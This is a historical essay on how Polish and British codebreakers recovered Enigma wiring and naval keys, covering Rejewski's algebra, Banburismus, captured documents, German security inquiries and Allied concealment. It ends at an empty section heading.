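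Uₖ = N P⁻ᵏ Q Pᵏ N⁻¹

He knew all six of the Us, and only N and Q were still unknown. To get rid of Q, he combined neighbouring Us. If U₁U₂ means U₁ followed by U₂, and T stands for N P N⁻¹, the algebra gives

U₂U₃ = T⁻¹ (U₁U₂) T

U₃U₄ = T⁻¹ (U₂U₃) T

Like the plugboard, T renames the letters in the cycles without changing the cycle lengths. Rejewski had used this property to tell that his first assumption about the entry wiring was wrong, because the products had different cycle lengths. Deavours suggested that teachers present the property as "the theorem that won World War II".

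To find T, Rejewski had to write the cycles of U₂U₃ under those of U₁U₂ in the right alignment. There were many possible alignments, but the same T also had to turn U₂U₃ into U₃U₄, and only one did both. In F.L.C.'s example each product has two cycles of thirteen letters. The correct alignment for one of them is

```
U₁U₂   AEPFTYBSNIKOD
U₂U₃   YDLWNUAKJCEVZ
U₃U₄   UZFTJRYEHXDSP
```

Six letters (A, D, E, K, N and Y) appear in both of the top two rows, and each has the same letter beneath it both times. For example, Y is beneath A, and D is beneath E.

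The last step was to get from T to the wheel. P runs through the alphabet in order, and T is what P looks like through the wiring of N. Rejewski could therefore write T as one long cycle, put the alphabet underneath and read off the wires:

```
AYURICXQMGOVSKEDZPLFWTNJHB
ABCDEFGHIJKLMNOPQRSTUVWXYZ
```

One wire joins A to A, another joins Y to B, and another joins U to C. Sliding the lower row along gives 26 versions of the wheel, which differ only in how far one face is turned relative to the other. He could find the right one later by testing them on messages.

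This gave him the wiring of the right-hand wheel. The army changed the order of the wheels every quarter, including between September and October, so a different wheel was on the right in October and he could work out its wiring in the same way. After that, the third wheel and the reflector were not difficult. The designers had intended the changes of order to increase the number of keys, and had not foreseen that they would put each wheel in turn in the only position where this method worked.

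### Could he have done it without the papers?

Rejewski considered Schmidt's material decisive, but he also described a way to manage without it. A codebreaker would need two days with the same or similar wheel settings but different plugboard settings. If the Germans had drawn each day's wheel setting at random from the 105,456 combinations, the chance of a repeat would have passed one half after about 380 days. Days with the same wheel setting would have the same cycle lengths, which would help the codebreaker find them, although days with different settings can also have the same lengths. The codebreaker would then still have had many cases to check. Lawrence (2005), in *Factoring for the Plugboard*, estimated that the plan would have taken four years to have a reasonable chance of success.

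The autumn of 1936, four years after the autumn of 1932, would have been a bad time to start. The Germans made no significant changes to the army's system before the end of 1935, and the Poles used those years to develop their methods. In October 1936 the Germans began to vary the number of plugboard cables, and in November they started changing the wheel order every day. The Poles could still have worked out the wiring from old messages, but they would then have had less than three years before the war to learn to find the daily keys under much harder conditions.

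Rejewski also doubted that the head of the Bureau would have paid several people for so long with no certainty of success. His doubt seems reasonable, because the Bureau had nearly stopped the work over a mistake about the entry wiring. The theft probably saved the Poles about four years, and it may have saved the whole project. But the stolen material could not replace the mathematics, as the French had shown.

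### Why new wheels did not stay secret

Changing the keys did not keep the wiring secret. Each day's messages used a new key but the same wheels, so they gave codebreakers more equations about the same unknowns. The Germans could make the old equations useless only by changing the machine. Rejewski estimated that there were between 100,000 and 200,000 military Enigmas during the war, all with the same wiring so that any unit could communicate with any other. A neural network that an enemy can query has a similar weakness, because its weights stay the same between queries.

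The Germans replaced the reflector in November 1937, just as the Poles completed their card index. The Poles reconstructed the new reflector and began the index again. The Germans made a more effective change in September 1938, when they had each army operator choose his own basic position for every message. The Poles could then no longer combine a day's messages into cycles. Late that year, the Germans issued two new wheels, IV and V. Operators now chose three wheels out of five, which raised the number of possible orders from six to sixty.

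These changes might have kept the new wheels secret for a long time. But the Sicherheitsdienst (SD), the Nazi party's security service, received the new wheels and kept the old procedure with a shared basic position. The Poles looked for a day when the SD had one of the original wheels on the right, assumed that one of the other two was also an original, and solved for the remaining wheel as Rejewski had solved for the third one in 1932. They recovered both new wheels this way. The army used the same wheels, so its better procedure could not keep their wiring secret.

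The procedure still protected most of the army's messages. The Poles would have needed far more equipment than they had to cover all sixty wheel orders, so they could read army traffic only when the machine held the three original wheels, about one time in ten. The SD adopted the new procedure on 1 July 1939, long after the Poles had worked out the wheels.

In 1941 the German navy was preparing to add a fourth wheel to its submarines' cipher machines. The designers faced a similar compatibility problem, because submarines with the new machine had to exchange messages with ships and shore stations that still had three wheels. They chose the wiring of the fourth wheel and its new reflector so that, at one position of the wheel, the two together acted exactly like the old reflector, making the new machine work like the old one.

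This helped Bletchley Park in two ways. First, the wiring of the new reflector depended on the wiring of the fourth wheel. If G is the wiring of the fourth wheel and R is the old reflector, the new reflector has to be G⁻¹ R G, so a codebreaker who worked out the wheel's wiring could calculate the reflector's. Second, submarines that used the compatible setting were still sending messages that Bletchley could attack as before. If an operator then set the fourth wheel to the wrong position, codebreakers who already had the day's key would face a message in which only the new parts were unknown. Bletchley had the wiring of both parts by the end of 1941, before the submarines switched to using all four wheels, though it still couldn't read most of their traffic for much of 1942.

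## What did captured documents add once the machine was known?

By August 1940 Bletchley Park had the wiring of all eight wheels in the German navy's Enigma, but Hut 8, the section Alan Turing had set up to attack naval Enigma, still could not read the navy's messages. The Poles had supplied wheels I to V a year earlier. In February 1940 the Royal Navy sank the submarine U-33 in the Irish Sea and took wheels VI and VII from the survivors. Wheel VIII was captured in August, but according to Erskine's *Breaking Naval Enigma (Dolphin and Shark)*, no one now knows how or where.

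### What Hut 8 still lacked

Bletchley searched for the daily settings Hut 8 needed with bombes, electromechanical machines that Turing had designed and his colleague Gordon Welchman had improved. A bombe could not work without a crib. Copeland's *Enigma* explains why, using a crib from Turing's manual in which the plaintext letter E became A at both the second and fifth positions. If current enters the wheels at position 2 on the wire that the plugboard joins to E, and the output is then fed into the wheels at position 5, the current must come back on the wire where it started. The plugboard setting doesn't affect this, much as it didn't affect Rejewski's cycle lengths. The bombe ran through the wheel positions and stopped wherever all such loops in the crib closed.

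Hut 8 had almost no cribs, because its staff had seen hardly any naval plaintext. Frank Birch, the head of Bletchley's naval section, thought his section was producing cribs of 90 per cent certainty. But some of the cribs he wanted Turing to use had 100,000 possible answers, which would have taken at least eight months to test. Hut 8 also had to test 336 wheel orders, compared with 60 for the army and air force. Turing had worked out by the end of 1939 how the navy disguised its starting positions, but he did not have the bigram tables.

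The first ship to yield useful documents was Schiff 26, a German armed trawler disguised as a Dutch one, which HMS Griffin boarded off Norway on 26 April 1940. According to *Captured Kriegsmarine Enigma Documents at Bletchley Park* (Erskine, 2008), it provided the plugboard connections and basic positions for 23 and 24 April, and a log with the plaintext of signals for the next two days. With these Hut 8 read six days of traffic, but it solved the first day only on 11 May and others after mid-June. Looters seem to have reached the ship's papers before naval intelligence could examine them. Birch believed that without the looting, Bletchley might have read naval Enigma continuously from May 1940, which Erskine considers speculative but reasonable.

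In October the navy dropped Ian Fleming's plan to crash-land a captured bomber in the sea and seize the German rescue boat. Turing and his colleague Peter Twinn went to Birch to protest. According to Birch's report, which Copeland quotes, they saw "very little hope, if any" of reading current messages in the coming months without a capture. With one, they expected to be able to read messages from day to day after an initial delay.

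### Rebuilding the bigram tables from an expired key list

On 4 March 1941, a British raiding force in Norway's Lofoten Islands boarded the trawler Krebs and found the key list for February. The keys had expired four days earlier, but the German navy kept using its February bigram tables until 15 June, and Hut 8 could use the old keys to rebuild them.

The method, which the staff called "Einsing", relied on the German word for "one". EINS was the commonest four-letter word in naval Enigma traffic, and about 90 per cent of genuine messages contained it. Erskine gives an example:

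1. The codebreakers took one day's wheel order and plugboard from the list and enciphered EINS at all 16,900 positions that the wheels could reach. (The stepping mechanism skipped the rest of the 17,576.)
2. They searched that day's messages for any of the resulting groups. At wheel position UCL, for example, EINS became XIDP, and XIDP occurred in one message.
3. They set an Enigma to UCL and typed in the cipher text from that point. If it produced EINS VIER ("one four"), they had the right position. If it produced EINS XGWU, the match was an accident. About one in four was right.
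4. They counted back to the start of the message to find its starting position, and used the day's basic position to recover the three letters that the operator had enciphered to get it. Comparing these with the groups sent openly at the head of the message gave them up to three entries in the bigram table.

A set contained nine tables, each with substitutes for 676 letter pairs, so the codebreakers had to repeat this many times. Each discovery filled two places, though, because if one pair stood for another, the second also stood for the first. According to the US Navy's *R.I.P. 401*, this arrangement halved the work of compiling the tables but considerably weakened security.

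### Two months of current keys

Harry Hinsley, of the naval section, then proposed seizing one of the weather ships that Germany kept in northern waters. In May 1941 the Royal Navy took the keys for June from the München, and on 28 June it took the keys for July from the Lauenburg. The June keys reached Bletchley three weeks before they came into force. At 2.37 a.m. on 1 June, Bletchley teleprinted the translation of a message that the German sender had timed at 0.17, though the two clocks may not have agreed.

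In the first 23 days of June, German submarines in the North Atlantic sighted no convoys. Copeland attributes this to the Admiralty using Hut 8's decrypts to reroute ships. Germany had only about 20 submarines there at the time, which must have made them easier to avoid. Erskine accepts that rerouting saved hundreds of thousands of tons of shipping, but calls one estimate of 1.5 to 2 million tons for the second half of 1941 over-simplistic.

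The largest haul of that spring came from the submarine U-110, which a party from HMS Bulldog boarded on 9 May after the crew had abandoned it. The party brought back an Enigma, the indicator book, the bigram tables, keys for April and June, special keys for officers' messages, and the short-signal book that submarines used for brief reports. Copeland judges that the capture was not of major significance to Hut 8, because the staff had already rebuilt the tables. Two of the staff later wrote histories of the section that do not mention the capture. Erskine credits the indicator book with greatly helping Hut 8 to develop its statistical methods. Copeland is right about the tables, which stayed in use for only five more weeks, and the June keys duplicated those from the München. But the indicator book stayed in force for about another six months, and the short-signal book let Bletchley start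 reading a type of message it could not read before.

U-110 also carried instructions for changing the keys in an emergency. When headquarters sent a code word, operators added numbers to the settings on their existing key sheets. This was quick, but it gave little protection if the enemy had the sheets. All the wheel numbers moved by the same amount, as did all the plugboard letters, so a codebreaker had only 8 × 26, or 208, combinations of wheel order and plugboard to try.

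Hut 8 could still break Dolphin, its name for the German navy's main cipher, used in home waters, after the July keys expired. Two months of plaintext had taught the staff how German signals were worded, so they could guess cribs. They had also learned to recognise the dummy messages that upset their statistics. Sale, in *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma*, writes that after a difficult first six days of August, Hut 8 failed to break Dolphin on only two days in the rest of the war, 18 and 19 September.

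### How Banburismus worked

Hut 8 had too little bombe time to test every wheel order for each crib. One bombe could do about 50 runs a day, so testing all 336 wheel orders would have taken it almost a week. In June 1941 Bletchley had five bombes and could usually spare only one for naval work. Turing had invented a way to find out beforehand which wheels were on the right and in the middle. The staff called it Banburismus, after Banbury, where a printer made the sheets they used.

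The codebreakers first used the bigram tables to recover the three letters each operator had enciphered at the day's basic position. Suppose two messages gave MGC and MGQ. Because the first two letters agree, the left-hand and middle wheels had started in the same places, and only the right-hand wheel's start differed, by an unknown distance of up to 25 places.

The staff found the distance by sliding one cipher text along the other and counting the columns where the letters matched. At the right distance, both letters in a column had been enciphered at the same wheel position, so wherever the plaintexts agreed, the cipher texts agreed too. Because some letters are much more common than others in German, this happened more often than the one time in 26 expected by chance. Crypto Cellar Research's *Home Waters Enigma* (1943), a US Navy officer's account from Bletchley, works through the traffic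 of 28 May. With the MGQ message moved nine places, the two texts agreed at 17 of 111 letters, compared with about four expected by chance. So the position Q stood for was nine places after the one C stood for.

Few pairs of messages gave such a clear answer. The staff therefore turned each count into a score and added up the scores from different pairs. A score of 20 points meant that the evidence had made an alignment ten times more likely. A punched-card section searched for longer repeats, using about 75,000 cards for a day of 500 messages.

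They then combined the distances. On 28 May, KAK and KAX were eight places apart and JAA and JAX were sixteen apart, so the positions behind A, K and X had to be spaced at equal intervals of eight. The staff tried to fit such fragments into a complete alphabet. Most arrangements failed because an Enigma swaps letters in pairs and never leaves a letter unchanged. Two alphabets remained, and the combined scores made one about 10²⁵ times more probable than the other.

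The staff also used the alphabet to identify the right-hand wheel. Wheels I to V each moved their neighbour at a different letter, and two messages would line up only if the middle wheel had not moved between their starting points. Each good match therefore ruled out some turning points, until only wheel III could be on the right. The staff then compared messages whose starting points shared only the first letter, which showed that the middle wheel was II or V. According to Sale, the navy always used at least one of wheels VI, VII and VIII, so one of these had to be on the left. That left six of the 336 possible orders to test. Erskine says that between three and 60 usually remained.

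Banburismus needed about 400 messages a day, though 300 would do if necessary. It also needed the current bigram tables, without which the staff could not tell which messages to compare.

### New tables in June and November 1941

The navy replaced the tables on 15 June 1941, midway through the first month for which Hut 8 had current keys. The staff could still read the messages, so rebuilding the tables was simple. Erskine estimates that the captured keys let Hut 8 break current traffic about two months sooner.

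When the navy changed the tables again, probably on 29 November, Hut 8 had no captured keys. In early December Bletchley had to put all its working bombes (12 out of 16) on the key for 30 November alone. Hut 8 resumed Banburismus only in January 1942, after a second raid near the Lofotens. On 26 December the raiders had taken the new tables and a new indicator book from the patrol boat Geier, and both reached Hut 8 on 1 January. These captures saved Turing from reconstructing the book's 17,576 three-letter groups. The tables stayed in force until March 1943. The Geier also carried a reserve set of tables, which was worthless because the navy never used it.

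By June 1943 Bletchley and its outstations had about 70 three-wheel bombes and could test all 336 wheel orders if necessary. Hut 8 stopped using Banburismus that September, so the bigram tables became less valuable to it even while they remained in force.

### Weather reports as cribs

The München had carried a weather codebook as well as keys. German forecasters depended on submarines for observations from the Atlantic. A submarine's operator used the codebook to turn his position and readings such as air pressure and wind into a short string of letters, which he enciphered on the Enigma. A shore station deciphered the report and passed it to a central weather station, which rebroadcast the data in a different cipher for other German users.

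Bletchley's weather section, Hut 10, had been reading this second cipher since February 1941. It could tell Hut 8 what the submarine had observed, but Hut 8 needed the codebook to work out which letters the operator had typed. With the book, the staff could encode the observations as he had and use the coded text as a crib.

### The loss of the submarine traffic in 1942

On 20 January 1942 the German navy issued a second edition of the weather codebook. On 1 February it brought the four-wheel Enigma into service on Triton, a cipher with its own keys for submarines in the Atlantic and Mediterranean. Bletchley called this cipher Shark, and Hut 8 could not read current Shark traffic again until 13 December.

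Copeland blames the fourth wheel for the loss of Shark. Erskine blames the wheel, the separate cipher and the new codebook together, which is a better explanation because Hut 8 had already worked out the new wheel's wiring. Without the codebook, Hut 8 had no weather cribs for its bombes. It could not fall back on Banburismus either, because the fourth wheel raised the number of messages needed to about 7,800 a day, more than any four-wheel cipher ever carried. The British apparently decided against a special operation to seize Shark papers because it might have alerted the Germans, and Hut 8 could then have lost the home-waters traffic too.

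The codebook came from U-559, which British forces caught near Port Said, Egypt, on 30 October 1942. Lieutenant Anthony Fasson, Able Seaman Colin Grazier and Tommy Brown, a 16-year-old canteen assistant, got papers out of the sinking submarine. Fasson and Grazier drowned when it suddenly went down, almost certainly while trying to bring out a four-wheel Enigma. Erskine points out that Hut 8 already had the wiring and did not need a machine, though people often tell the story as if the machine were the prize. An Admiralty order of May 1942 had still called for "every effort" to capture one.

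The papers, which included the second edition of the weather codebook, reached Hut 8 on 24 November. After hundreds of bombe runs, the staff discovered that the submarines enciphered their weather reports at the setting compatible with three-wheel machines. A bombe could test 60 wheel orders on such a message in about 17 hours. If the submarines had made full use of the fourth wheel, the same test would have taken 442 hours. Because they had not, Hut 8 was able to break the cipher with the new codebook and the bombes it already had.

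The weather book remained useful until 10 March 1943, when the German navy issued a third edition. Hut 8 warned the Admiralty that it might lose the traffic for months, but it was reading the traffic again within nine days because Fasson and Grazier had also saved the current short-signal book. When a submarine reported a convoy, British direction-finding stations could locate the submarine, and the Admiralty knew which of its convoys was nearby, so Hut 8 could guess the contents of the report and look up the code groups. Sale re-created one such report for the film *Enigma*. In it, a convoy in grid square BD1491, on a course of 70 degrees at ten knots, gives the crib CKSA KAFV MWZJ QKDX QRZA. The crib lacks only the last two letters of the message, which identified the submarine.

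Hut 8 used such cribs to solve Shark for 90 of the 112 days to the end of June, though sometimes a week or more late. Erskine thinks that without the papers from U-559, Shark would have stayed unreadable at least until the first four-wheel bombes came into service that June.

### How long each capture stayed useful

| Item | Source | When it stopped being current |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels VI and VII | U-33, February 1940 | End of the war |
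| Settings and log for 23–26 April 1940 | Schiff 26, 26 April 1940 | Within a day |
| Keys for February 1941 | Krebs, 4 March 1941 | Four days before the capture |
| Keys for June 1941 | München and U-110, May 1941 | 30 June 1941 |
| Keys for July 1941 | Lauenburg, 28 June 1941 | 31 July 1941 |
| Indicator book | U-110, 9 May 1941 | Apparently November 1941 |
| Weather codebook, first edition | München, May 1941 | 20 January 1942 |
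| Bigram tables | Geier, 26 December 1941 | 1 March 1943 |
| Weather codebook, second edition | U-559, 30 October 1942 | 10 March 1943 |
| Short-signal book | U-559, 30 October 1942 | After June 1943 |

An item's worth depended on more than its dates. The Krebs keys had expired before they were captured, yet Hut 8 got the tables from them. *R.I.P. 401* describes the secrets of a captured wheel as "permanently possessed", whereas all the papers eventually went out of date.

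The same study says the Allies gained much less from captures than from German mistakes, but Sale considers the captures essential. The study covers only the years when the United States was at war, and by then the British had done the hardest part. The Americans never had to reconstruct the indicator book, for example, because the British gave them a copy. For 1941 and for Shark in 1942, the evidence favours Sale. Both times, Hut 8 knew the wiring but began reading current traffic only after the British captured papers from a ship or submarine.

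Hut 8 lacked wiring again on 1 July 1943, when the German navy introduced another fourth wheel and another reflector. It read none of that month's Shark traffic until 19 July, when it found the key for the 16th and used it to work out the new wiring. Allied forces had already captured both parts in North Africa but had not sent them to England, because they thought Bletchley had all the wheels it needed.

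## Did the owners notice, and what did they do?

German codebreakers found proof in 1939 that Poland had been reading Enigma messages, and the German navy later investigated the security of its own Enigma several times. Yet the armed forces were still using the original wheels when the war ended. Most of the investigators were looking for a traitor or a captured set of keys, and many of their remedies protected only against those threats. The Allies kept the investigators misdirected by hiding the sources of their information.

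### The Polish papers

*Der Fall WICHER*, a declassified US National Security Agency article by Meyer, uses captured documents and postwar interrogations to reconstruct what the Germans found after defeating Poland. One German officer remembered three deciphered messages from a German cruiser that had been in Spanish waters in 1937. Other papers showed that two mathematics students from Posen had been earning exceptionally large salaries. Captured Poles admitted that their side had broken the Enigma but gave no details, and the mathematicians who could have supplied them had escaped.

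The papers went to a Captain Kempe at the army high command. Wilhelm Fenner, a senior codebreaker at the separate high command of the armed forces, was on bad terms with Kempe and never saw them. Kempe told him only that the papers clearly showed someone had broken the Enigma. Fenner would not state this as fact even after the war. He thought the Poles might occasionally have read a few messages that operators had sent on the same setting.

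The Germans restudied the machine and saw that an operator who enciphered his starting position twice could give away the key, the weakness Rejewski had exploited. But they doubted that the Poles had used it, because doing so would have taken either a special deciphering machine or a long operation with Hollerith punched-card sorters. They changed the procedure early in 1940. According to Meyer, they also raised the number of plugboard cables from six to ten, which multiplied the possible plugboard settings by about 1,500.

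Neither change altered the wheels' wiring. The first British bombes, which went into service that year, relied on cribs and did not need a doubled starting position or the plugboard setting.

The Germans returned to the case several times. In 1940 they searched French files and learned that someone in their high command had sold France information about a different cipher in the early 1930s, but they never traced him. In 1943 or 1944 two Polish officers in a prison camp in Hamburg volunteered that Poland had read the army's Enigma for several years before the war. They said a German change had ended this, but they couldn't say when. The cryptographer who questioned them "did not bother to get details of the Polish method", and his colleagues concluded that the danger had passed.

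### Radar, traitors and bad luck

After more submarines were sunk in 1941, Admiral Dönitz, who commanded the German navy's submarines, suspected that the British were reading Enigma messages. *Human factors and missed solutions to Enigma design weaknesses* (Thimbleby, 2016) recounts that the high command offered other explanations, such as leaks and air reconnaissance, and concluded that the machine was secure. *The German Navy Evaluates Its Cryptographic Security, October 1941* (Mulligan, 1985) describes a review from that autumn, which also found no problem.

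The evidence was much stronger by August 1943. The navy reviewed its submarines' meetings at sea and found that Allied forces had appeared at every one over a period of days early that month. The same month, German military intelligence passed on a report from an agent in the US Navy Department, whom it considered its best source in Washington. He said the Americans were reading the orders sent to submarines. According to Meyer, the navy left the matter unresolved and preferred to blame radar and treason.

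In March 1944, Allied forces sank a submarine and the tanker Brake at a meeting point in the Indian Ocean, without first sending an aircraft to make the attack look like the result of a chance sighting. This set off another crisis over the ciphers. The German navy eventually conceded that the Allies had almost certainly read its submarine messages for a short time in 1943. It still believed they could do so only by capturing or buying all the cipher material, including the secret word for emergency key changes.

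*Search for Security*, Ratcliff's study of the surviving naval inquiries, finds that the investigators used flawed methods and would not seriously consider rather obvious signs. Thimbleby attributes this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. That is probably part of the reason, but Allied radar and direction-finding did locate submarines, so investigators could explain many of the losses without suspecting that Enigma had been compromised. Dönitz was still blaming aircraft with radar when he stood trial at Nuremberg.

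Nobody could put all the evidence together. The navy apparently knew nothing of the Polish decrypts. The armed forces high command did not know about the agent in Washington, because a 1940 order from Hitler restricted secrets to people who needed them. A similar rule had protected the Poles, whose officers could not reveal a method they had never been told.

### What the number of settings hid

German cryptographers also had a technical reason for their confidence. Ratcliff argues in *Delusions of Intelligence* that, in an age of punched cards, the number of possible substitutions seemed to guarantee security. The US Navy's *R.I.P. 401*, published by Crypto Cellar Research, reports that German codebreakers captured at the end of the war believed they had progressed so far at an early stage that "further study was useless".

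The Germans had done some calculations of Enigma's security. The Army Security Agency's *Notes on German High Level Cryptography and Cryptanalysis* (1946), an American report based on interrogations and captured papers, says that a Dr Pietsch of the army high command had worked out that the plugboard Enigma was safe up to 20,000 letters a day. Other studies concluded that a codebreaker would need about 30 messages on the same setting. Those limits applied to the attacks that the Germans knew how to make, and did not cover an enemy with a good crib and many bombes.

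According to the Army Security Agency, the Germans failed to see that danger because their security studies were theoretical and their analysts never got real traffic to work on. The analysts therefore had no idea how many cribs a patient enemy could collect from routine messages. In July 1944 a naval report accepted that the Enigma could be solved by someone willing to build extraordinary machinery. Its writers could imagine a suitable machine, but they thought the question did not yet justify the difficulty of building it.

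Lieutenant Frowein, a junior officer in the naval high command, came closest to noticing. In 1944 he showed how to solve the three-wheel Enigma from a crib of 25 letters (Meyer gives the length as 50). He pointed out that the work could be done on ordinary card-sorting machines with a catalogue of 70,000 cards. The first sort would take 200 machine-hours, the second would take eight, and later ones would be shorter. The Americans estimated that ten sorters could test one crib in a day.

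A three-wheel army Enigma had about 1.6 × 10²⁰ settings, which is 60 wheel orders times 17,576 wheel positions times the number of plugboard settings. Frowein had reduced the search to a day's work for ten office machines. He also noticed that an enemy could have punched the cards at the start of the war and used them for as long as the three-wheel machine remained in service, because the cards depended on the wiring and not on the daily key. The navy decorated him and ordered new wheels, but the order came too late to matter.

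### Did the Germans know?

The Army Security Agency concluded in 1946 that Germany never got a hint that the Allies were reading its high-grade ciphers. Meyer disagrees. He thinks that from 1943 the Germans behaved as if they knew the Allies were attacking Enigma with machines on a large scale, and that German officers had suspected more than they told interrogators.

Some of his evidence is strong. After the Allies landed in North Africa in late 1942, General Martini, the air force's chief signals officer, said the Enigma was only 80 per cent secure and banned sending operational orders by radio. In 1944 army cryptographers called the navy's Enigma procedures "totally inadequate". They also thought an enemy with extensive machinery could solve the army's Enigma from four messages on the same setting. For the Ardennes offensive that December, the army sent its operational orders by courier.

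Other evidence is weaker. A prisoner in North Africa told the Germans that the British and Americans shared a large "park" of Hollerith equipment. Meyer suspects this was a garbled reference to Bletchley Park, but nobody followed it up. Army investigators also studied how a treacherous clerk could choose his starting positions to reveal the day's key. They found that five such positions would be enough and that inspectors could not detect the trick. They therefore understood how an Enigma key could leak through the traffic, but they were still thinking about a traitor.

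Meyer is right that "not even a hint" goes too far. But if the Germans had been sure that the enemy was reading Enigma, they would have replaced it or stopped using it for secrets. Instead, they moved some of their most important messages to other channels and kept sending the rest by Enigma. One channel they trusted more was the cipher teleprinter, which the Allies were also reading.

### Rules written for capture

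The Germans had considered that a machine might fall into enemy hands. The navy's general regulations for the Enigma, a 38-page pocket booklet issued in 1941, told crews to dispose of the machine and its wheels if capture was imminent. The booklet also forbade photographs of the machine and limited the number of people who knew how it was used. One section covered changing the key when security was in danger, and a much longer one covered emergency changes.

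*The Enigma, General Procedure*, a German naval manual, had to be burned or otherwise destroyed if it was in danger of capture. The German Navy's *Enigma Offizier and Staff Procedure* (1940) added that copies in red, water-soluble print should be stowed where water could reach them. The navy also had a booklet on keeping ciphers secure after cipher material was lost. Americans found a copy on the captured submarine U-505, along with two Enigmas, two boxes of wheels and a folder of current instructions.

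Heinz Bonatz, who had headed the navy's codebreaking service, stated the assumption explicitly in a 1970 book. Ratcliff quotes his claim that "all necessary measures were taken" in case an enemy got hold of a machine. Bonatz was defending his service's reputation 25 years after the war, but the regulations support him. An emergency key change left the wheels as they were, so it made sense only if the navy believed that an enemy with a machine but no valid key could read nothing.

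This belief was too optimistic, but American analysts found a more serious fault in the regulations. According to *R.I.P. 401*, the paragraph on what the Enigma's security depended on made no allowance for enemy codebreaking. The rules on safes, soluble ink and careful accounting could stop someone from taking a key sheet, but they could not stop an enemy from working out the settings from the messages. The booklet remained unchanged throughout the war.

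### Emergency keys

If the navy feared that the enemy had its current keys, it could order ships to start using the next set early. Every navy did this, but it worked only for ships that already had the next set on board, and only if the enemy had not captured that too. Otherwise the navy used the "catchword" procedure, which generated new keys from the old ones. One change for submarines in the Atlantic worked like this:

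1. Headquarters issued the order "Bellatrix 1336", to take effect on 15 November 1943.
2. Each captain turned to the five-figure tables that he carried for navigation and looked up the logarithm of the tangent of 13 degrees 36 minutes. It is 9.38368, and he took the last three digits, 3, 6 and 8.
3. He added 3 to the number of each moving wheel on his key sheet. Wheels 7, 1 and 4 became 2, 4 and 7, because the count started again after 8.
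4. He advanced the letters for the three right-hand rings by 6, so O, H and T became U, N and Z.
5. He advanced every plugboard letter by 8, so a cable that would have joined B and F now joined J and N.

Some ciphers used a word instead of a number. The word for a change in September 1944 was *Bohne* (bean), whose letters are the 2nd, 15th, 8th, 14th and 5th in the alphabet.

A captain already had everything he needed, but an enemy with the key sheet had only 208 combinations to test. The American analysts suggested shifting each wheel by a different amount, which would have raised the number to 8,736. That would have delayed a codebreaker working by hand but made little difference to one with a bombe.

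The procedure also gave no protection against an enemy who was recovering the keys from the traffic. Hut 8 and its American counterparts expected to find a new key every day or two, and a catchword only gave them another key to find.

As losses at sea mounted, the navy began to fear treason and used its emergency measure routinely, which made matters worse. American codebreakers soon learned how the measure used the navigation tables. When the navy introduced a new catchword, "Venus", at the time of the Allied invasion of France, the codebreakers guessed that it worked like Bellatrix and broke the emergency key in less than an hour.

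### Secrets that only one crew knew

After the Allies repeatedly broke up meetings where submarines were to refuel, the navy tried basing a key on personal details. It sent one submarine a message telling the officers how to work out the key for a later message. The first letter of the setting was the third letter of the first name of a certain lieutenant's mother, and the other letters came from the names of two watch officers and the ship's doctor. The officers then had to shift the plugboard letters by the first digit of a particular sailor's street address.

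No captured document would have contained these answers, so the trick was a sensible precaution against a traitor ashore or a stolen key sheet. It was much less useful against codebreaking, because the names produced only four letters and the address a single digit, which gives about four million combinations. Bombes were built to search through wheel positions, so a codebreaker with a good crib could probably have found the settings without knowing the answers.

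Giving each submarine its own complete key was a better idea. The navy issued these special keys so that headquarters could send one submarine a message that the others couldn't read. American analysts found many weaknesses in them. For example, the keys were valid for every month of the year, and the plugboard changed only three times a month. Even so, the Allies broke only two of the special keys in use during the war, both belonging to besieged fortresses.

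The likely reason is that each special key carried few messages. Codebreakers needed traffic to work on and cribs to test, and a single submarine would have supplied little of either. Meyer makes a similar point about German precautions in general. The Germans spread their messages over more and more keys to limit how much traffic the capture or betrayal of one would expose. They had misjudged the threat, but these changes still made Allied codebreaking much harder.

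### How the Allies hid their success

The Allies could not act too openly on the messages they decrypted. If a convoy avoided every submarine, or an aircraft appeared at every secret meeting, the Germans would have reason to suspect that their messages were being read. Ratcliff describes the Allies' rule that a commander could act on information from decrypted messages only if a second source, such as a prisoner or a direction-finding report, could explain how he knew. Sometimes the Allies first sent an aircraft over a target so that its crew would see the target and the enemy would see the aircraft.

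The Allies also disguised the source of the information they sent to commanders. Reports often attributed the information to "Boniface", an imaginary agent in German headquarters. If the Germans had obtained one of these reports, they would have looked for another traitor.

Secrecy was hardest to keep at the moment of capture, when many people could see what had happened. The seizure of the disguised trawler Schiff 26 in April 1940 is the clearest failure. According to Erskine, the news reached most of the men at the Scapa Flow naval base in Orkney. Looting deprived the British of papers they needed and also put the remaining ones at risk, because a rumour that reached Germany could have prompted a change of keys or tables. A naval inquiry cast doubt on the intelligence officer who reported the looting, calling him "overwrought". Erskine thinks the officer's report was a model one, and that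 the navy may have disliked what it revealed.

The Allies kept the secret for almost three decades after the war, and their silence convinced Bonatz too. He argued in 1970 that the Allied specialists he had talked to would surely have mentioned such a triumph, and that his own service would have seen signs of it in the Allied messages it read. But according to the Army Security Agency, the Germans could not solve the high-grade systems that carried this information between Britain and America, so the messages Bonatz's service could read were the ones least likely to contain the evidence. He held to his view until Britain admitted the truth in 1974.

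### How the Allies found their own leak

German codebreakers also had to hide their successes. *German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a history by the US Navy's codebreaking organisation, OP-20-G, describes a secret German bulletin that the Allies captured in Italy in September 1944. Its printed introduction warned that if the enemy learned that the Germans were deciphering his messages, he would change his ciphers and destroy months or even years of work. Staff could radio urgent results to commanders only in exceptional cases, after rewording them and removing any reference to the source.

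The Germans did not follow their instructions carefully enough. The Allies were reading the German navy's messages to submarines, which sometimes contained information that could only have come from reading an Allied cipher. OP-20-G admits that its analysts might never have proved the leak if the Germans had obeyed the instructions.

Once the Allies had proof, they changed ciphers fairly quickly. *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, an account of the same events, dates the demonstration that the Germans were reading Naval Cipher No. 3 to May 1943. Its replacement, No. 5, came into force on 10 June. By October and November the Allies had evidence that No. 5 was compromised too. The account also notes that compromises were hard to prove and that the reaction to them was delayed. But the Allies could check for a compromise by looking for their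 own secrets in the enemy's messages, a method the Germans lacked.

Owners also learned from their own captures. Meyer reports that the British army changed all its systems in 1942 after capturing a German radio intelligence company in North Africa, whose papers would have shown which British messages it could read. He thinks organisations generally adopt a completely new cipher only after such a shock.

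The Allies also looked for their own mistakes. *Misplaced trust in signal security*, a Times Higher Education review of Ratcliff's book, describes specialist teams that attacked their own side's ciphers and monitored its traffic for errors. The German studies had lacked this kind of practical test.

### New parts that never reached the front

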